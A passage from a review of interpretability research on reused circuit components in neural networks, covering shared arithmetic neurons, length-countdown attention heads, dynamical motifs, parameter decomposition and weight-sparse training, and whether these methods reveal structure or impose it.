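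They then copied the result from one task into another. When the result from "six months after August" was copied into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of the swaps from months to addition gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none made the model answer with a month. The model distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. In the other direction, the model converted sums from addition problems into the right month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. A component that every task merely needs to work would not carry a particular number from one task to another.

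Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output weights point strongly along the directions that carry the result of addition. The corresponding sets for months, weekdays and hours had 16, 15 and 26 neurons, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28. Ablating the 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

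This is compatible with the finding that neuron circuits rarely overlap. All four tasks here involve addition, and Li and Subramani did find substantial overlap between the two sets of science questions.

The 28 neurons also form six clusters that are closer to repeated copies. Each represents the sum on a circle with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. For 18 + 4 = 22, the clusters for 2, 5 and 10 represent the remainders 0, 2 and 2, and the larger circles help distinguish 22 from numbers such as 12 and 32. Ablating only the two neurons for the circle of 2, which separate odd sums from even ones, made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

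The clusters do similar jobs at different scales, but their neurons don't all handle inputs the same way. Each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results together. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one set for each of the two numbers being added, while the others respond to both numbers through both sets.

### Counting down to a target length

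*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks how much text remains before a target length. It begins with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'."

To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers copied activations from a prompt for a shorter sentence into a prompt for a longer one. Copying them at the token "-word" made the model more likely to end the sentence early, but only up to layer 18, so something in that layer had to pass the length on. Three heads in layer 18 took in noticeably more from this token than the others. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. Their combined output rose steadily as the sentence neared the target length.

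The model also uses lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as if the whole prompt had contained shorter strings.

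They also compared the three heads' keys in sentence prompts, random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another whose key was most similar. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line (r² of 0.93 to 0.97), as expected if the model represents length in the same way across prompt types but in different units. This is good evidence of a shared representation.

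The evidence that the heads count down in ordinary text is weaker. Dunefsky and colleagues averaged the attention output of layer 18 at fixed distances from the end of a sentence and searched a large collection of text for similar activity. They found it near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes, lines of haiku and cells in text tables. But they selected the examples by hand, and the averages include every head in the layer. They did not ablate the three heads. Ablating them while the model completes a hash or a table would show whether it needs them for that task.

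The comparison with another model is closer to the biological idea of a motif, because it involves two separately trained networks, much like finding the same wiring pattern in two animals. Earlier researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar arrangement to decide where to break lines. In both models, the key for a given length most closely matches the query from the same position in the text. The similarity might arise because this arrangement represents many lengths efficiently in a few dimensions, in which case unrelated models could easily learn it.

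### Recurring patterns of activity

The recurring unit can also be a pattern of activity. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained small recurrent networks on 15 tasks modelled on experiments with people and animals. In one task, a network receives a cue indicating a direction, keeps that direction in memory after the cue disappears, and then responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction.

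At each time step, a network updates its activity h by

h(next) = 0.8 h + 0.2 f(W h + V u + b)

where W contains the connections between units, V the connections from the inputs, u the inputs and b a constant for each unit. One of the inputs identifies the task. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that this equation leaves unchanged while the inputs stay the same. To remember a direction, the network uses a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Activity settles at one point on the ring and stays there after the cue disappears.

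Driscoll and colleagues call such structures dynamical motifs. To test whether two tasks share one, they changed the task input from one task's to the other's in steps of 5% and tracked the fixed points. In the two memory tasks, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, which suggests that both tasks use the same ring. A break would not prove that two tasks use separate motifs, because a different path between the inputs might avoid the break.

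They then grouped units by how much their activity varied in each phase of each task, and switched off one group at a time. Switching off a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In the task of responding in the remembered direction, switching off this group hardly changed the fixed points while the cue was visible, but the ring no longer moved into a position where it could affect the output when it was time to respond. Switching off the group for responding in the opposite direction had little effect on the fixed points for same-direction responses.

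The ablations by Driscoll and colleagues are better evidence of modular reuse than the component circuits in language models, because switching off each group of units affected the tasks that needed a particular operation and largely spared the rest. But the tasks share operations by design, and the boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary. Driscoll and colleagues sometimes switched off two neighbouring groups together. In networks whose units could have negative activity, similar structure existed but did not line up with individual units, so switching off units would not isolate it.

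Reusing motifs also made learning faster. Driscoll and colleagues taught previously trained networks to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. They trained only the input weights for this new task and kept all the existing connections fixed. Networks that had learned only two related tasks, which together used the necessary motifs, learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned it more slowly and less reliably.

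*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) includes the 15 tasks among its datasets for testing methods that try to work out a network's computation from its activity.

### How researchers found the reused parts

Researchers did not find any of these parts by searching for recurring wiring. Merullo and colleagues used path patching, Dunefsky and colleagues combined patching with the size of the heads' outputs, and Driscoll and colleagues analyzed activity and fixed points. Feucht and colleagues used weights to select the 28 neurons, but only after interventions had shown which directions to look for. Wang identified a community of heads from weights, and ablating it disrupted copying, but it was a densely connected group, not a small recurring pattern.

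A motif search could easily have missed some of the clearest cases of reuse. The three countdown heads are all in one layer, as are the 28 addition neurons, so there are no edges within either group. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, the connections between units are the same in every task, and the inputs determine which dynamical motif is active.

The circuit in GPT-2 Medium contains connections between its heads. If its three inhibition heads all affect the same five mover heads, they form 30 bi-fans, but all 30 belong to a single mechanism.

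## Splitting or sparsifying weights before looking for patterns

Attention heads and neurons are hard to use as nodes in a motif search because each can serve several functions, and a single function can be spread across many of them. To get more discrete parts, researchers have either split the weights of a trained network into simple pieces (parameter decomposition) or trained a new network in which almost every weight is zero (weight-sparse training).

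### Splitting a weight matrix

The pieces are usually rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix measures how much of its input lies along one direction and outputs that amount along another. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways.

Suppose a layer turns the input (x, y) into (2x + y, 3y). Split A consists of the pieces (2x, 0) and (y, 3y), and split B consists of (2x + 2y, 0) and (−y, 3y). Both add up to the same layer, but they need different pieces for different inputs:

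| Input | Output | Pieces needed in split A | Pieces needed in split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | First | First |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | Second | Both |
| (1, −1) | (1, −3) | Both | Second |

If the network receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1), split A needs just one piece per input. The same is true of split B if the network receives only (1, 0) and (1, −1). The best split therefore depends on the network's inputs as well as its weights.

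The approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which split a network's full set of parameters into components. The next version, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, used rank-one pieces and learned to predict which of them each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a whole language model. They set four requirements:

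- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Removing any combination of the other pieces, completely or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement prevents pieces from counting as unnecessary just because they cancel each other. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so both count as necessary.

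Training works as follows:

1. Each weight matrix gets a large supply of pieces. A remainder term holds any difference between their sum and the original matrix, and training keeps this term small.
2. A second network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. The program multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.3 can lose up to 70% of its strength, and a piece with an importance of 0 can disappear. Some of these numbers are random. Others come from an adversarial search for the combination that does the most damage.
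4. The program adjusts the pieces and the second network to keep the output close to the original while making the importances small. An extra penalty on pieces that are important for many tokens discourages combining unrelated jobs in one piece.

In split B, for example, halving the first piece changes the output for (0, 1) from (1, 3) to (0, 3), so the program cannot treat that piece as unimportant for that input.

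### The pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Training used 9,972 of the pieces, and each token needed 205 on average.

| Version of the model | Prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
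| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The third requirement was only partly met. The divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps (0 would mean they were identical), so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces still affect the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want perfect robustness, because an adversary can also exploit accidental noise in unused parts of the weights. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

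When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available. This stability is useful for counting motifs, because the counts would otherwise depend on how many nodes the researchers chose to provide.

A single piece can also span multiple attention heads. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing their joint contribution destroyed this attention in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. A graph of pieces shows this as one shared mechanism, where a graph of heads would show several copies of a previous-token head.

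### Cheaper decompositions

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts that a model uses on chosen inputs. A catch-all component for each matrix holds everything else. It stays on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the chosen inputs, so the other components must be able to reproduce the output there without it.

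Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 pieces of the four-layer model that handle CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Finding them took about 7% of the computing needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces predicted CSS much as the original did, but it failed on English and on other programming languages.

They also tested the method on a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They chose two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to the numpy phrase and one specific to the pandas phrase. Within each pair, they swapped the directions the pieces write to. The model then gave "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, with little change on other text. Training had not optimised the pieces for swapping, so this is good evidence that they carry the two associations.

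In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) link each piece to a feature of the activations, so that the piece is on only when the feature is active. They train the pieces to reproduce one weight matrix's output instead of the whole model's. This let them decompose one matrix in each of three larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

In a test of pieces taken from Gemma-2-2B, a language model saw five texts and had to pick out the one that came from a different piece than the others. It was right 62% of the time for Cao and colleagues' pieces and 20% of the time, which is chance, for pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Bushnaq and colleagues' older method needs careful tuning for each model, which may explain part of the gap. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Their pieces are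 easier to interpret but give a weaker guarantee about what the network needs.

### Do the pieces recur?

Some pieces serve more than one task. In the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 pieces for the numpy and pandas phrases, and 32 of them seemed to serve both. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her" and "The prince lost" with "his". The graph for the princess phrase had 150 pieces, and 95 of these also appeared at the same position in the graph for the prince phrase. This is reuse of single parts, like the shared attention heads in GPT-2 Medium.

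The network may also use two copies of one pattern for the same pair of prompts. In the strongest path for each prompt, four pieces carry information about gender from "princess" or "prince" to the next word. The pieces differ between the prompts, but they come from the same four matrices in the same order. This resemblance is only suggestive, because the architecture limits the routes such information can take. The "prince" pieces are also less specific to gender and seem to supply "his" as a default.

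A piece belongs to one matrix, so it cannot itself recur in another layer. Researchers looking for copies across layers would have to match pieces by their jobs and connections. Cao and colleagues' score for the link between two pieces could supply the edges:

link = average activity of the first piece while the second is on × (output direction of first · input direction of second)

Like Ameisen and colleagues' adjustment to virtual weights, the score removes many interference weights. Cao and colleagues used it to rank connections and find pieces behind the name task in GPT-2 small. In one part of the circuit, a piece that detects repeated names and an induction piece both feed an inhibition piece. Bushnaq and colleagues followed paths through their graphs by hand. To find motifs, researchers would have to count such patterns across the whole graph and compare the counts with those in random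 graphs that keep each piece's matrix and degrees.

Those counts might not be stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same trained model from different random starts, the best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces. In the much narrower numpy and pandas test, two runs agreed strongly. Each comparison repeated the decomposition of a single model, so finding the same motifs in separately trained models would be stronger evidence.

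### Training networks to be sparse

Researchers can also build sparsity into training. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. It produced visible modules in small networks. However, a preference for short connections creates local patterns by itself, so a motif search in these networks faces the same problem that Artzy-Randrup and colleagues raised about brains.

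*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, trains models to predict Python code while directly limiting the number of connections. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps shrinks gradually during training, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

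Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction error.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections in the whole model, so most of these connections serve other purposes.

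Another circuit tracks whether the variable "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position where the code defines its type. A later head finds that position by matching the name, then copies the type forward. The induction circuit has the same form, with one head labelling a position and another using the label to find it. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share "universal circuit motifs", and resemblances like this one would support the idea.

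In a sparse network, researchers can count every non-zero weight as an edge without choosing a threshold. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage of sparse weights is being certain that the interactions are sparse, with no interference weights. Connection swaps would also work, since most possible edges are absent. The swaps should stay within each matrix, because the training rule gives every matrix the same share of non-zero weights. The rule also tries to leave each neuron at least four non-zero weights. Since both properties come from the training rule, neither is evidence of what the network learned.

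Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Removing more weights while keeping the total number of parameters fixed makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both the extra computing and this limit as problems.

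Most non-zero weights in sparse models also remain hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed MLP weights one at a time and had a language model write a rule for where each one matters. The rules held up on new text for 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

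Removing weights after training does not have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer and compared its circuits for recognising 100 kinds of object with the original model's. Removing 90% of the weights nearly quadrupled a measure of how modular the weights were, but it also slightly increased the number of nodes in the circuits. The flight-control networks in the earlier motif study were also pruned after training, so their distinctive motif counts do not necessarily mean that their computations became simpler.

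### Revealed or imposed?

Parameter decomposition is meant to describe structure that a network already has. The strongest evidence that it does so comes from toy models whose mechanisms researchers know in advance. Vigouroux and Sharkey used a small network with a separate mechanism for each of 100 inputs. When they targeted three inputs, the method found exactly the right three mechanisms, and these stayed inactive for the other inputs.

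*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model built from logical operations, cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting graph misrepresents how the model computes its output, even though the output stays the same.

The best counterargument is that the training objective rewards any description with few active pieces, whether or not the network is organised that way. The example of splits A and B shows that the weights alone do not determine a single decomposition, and the moderate agreement between runs suggests that the full objective may not either. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct one.

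Success on toy models doesn't resolve this objection, because those networks have separate mechanisms by design. Jonas and Kording's cell-type model also did well when cells had distinct types, but it still sorted cells into distinct types when they varied continuously. The equivalent test would be to decompose a network that has no separable mechanisms and check whether the method still finds some.

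Weight-sparse training imposes sparsity on a new network, which raises the question of whether dense networks compute in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the text, and they correctly predicted that very long lists would cause it to make errors. Dense models of similar ability made the same errors.

They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This is weaker evidence than the shared mistake, because the bridges were trained to make the two models correspond.

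Even in a sparse model, the step that extracts a circuit can itself create structure. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task. The model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although training had not taught the model to do it. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

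In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes the failures to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

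Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem in graphs of pieces. Pruning without adversarial ablations reduced the "princess" graph from 150 pieces to six. The six-piece graph gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. When an adversary could weaken the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005, while the larger graph kept it at 0.443. The pruning method could therefore easily determine which motifs a search finds. Drori's nonsense task suggests a useful control, because a motif that is just as common in circuits for meaningless tasks probably comes from the pruning.
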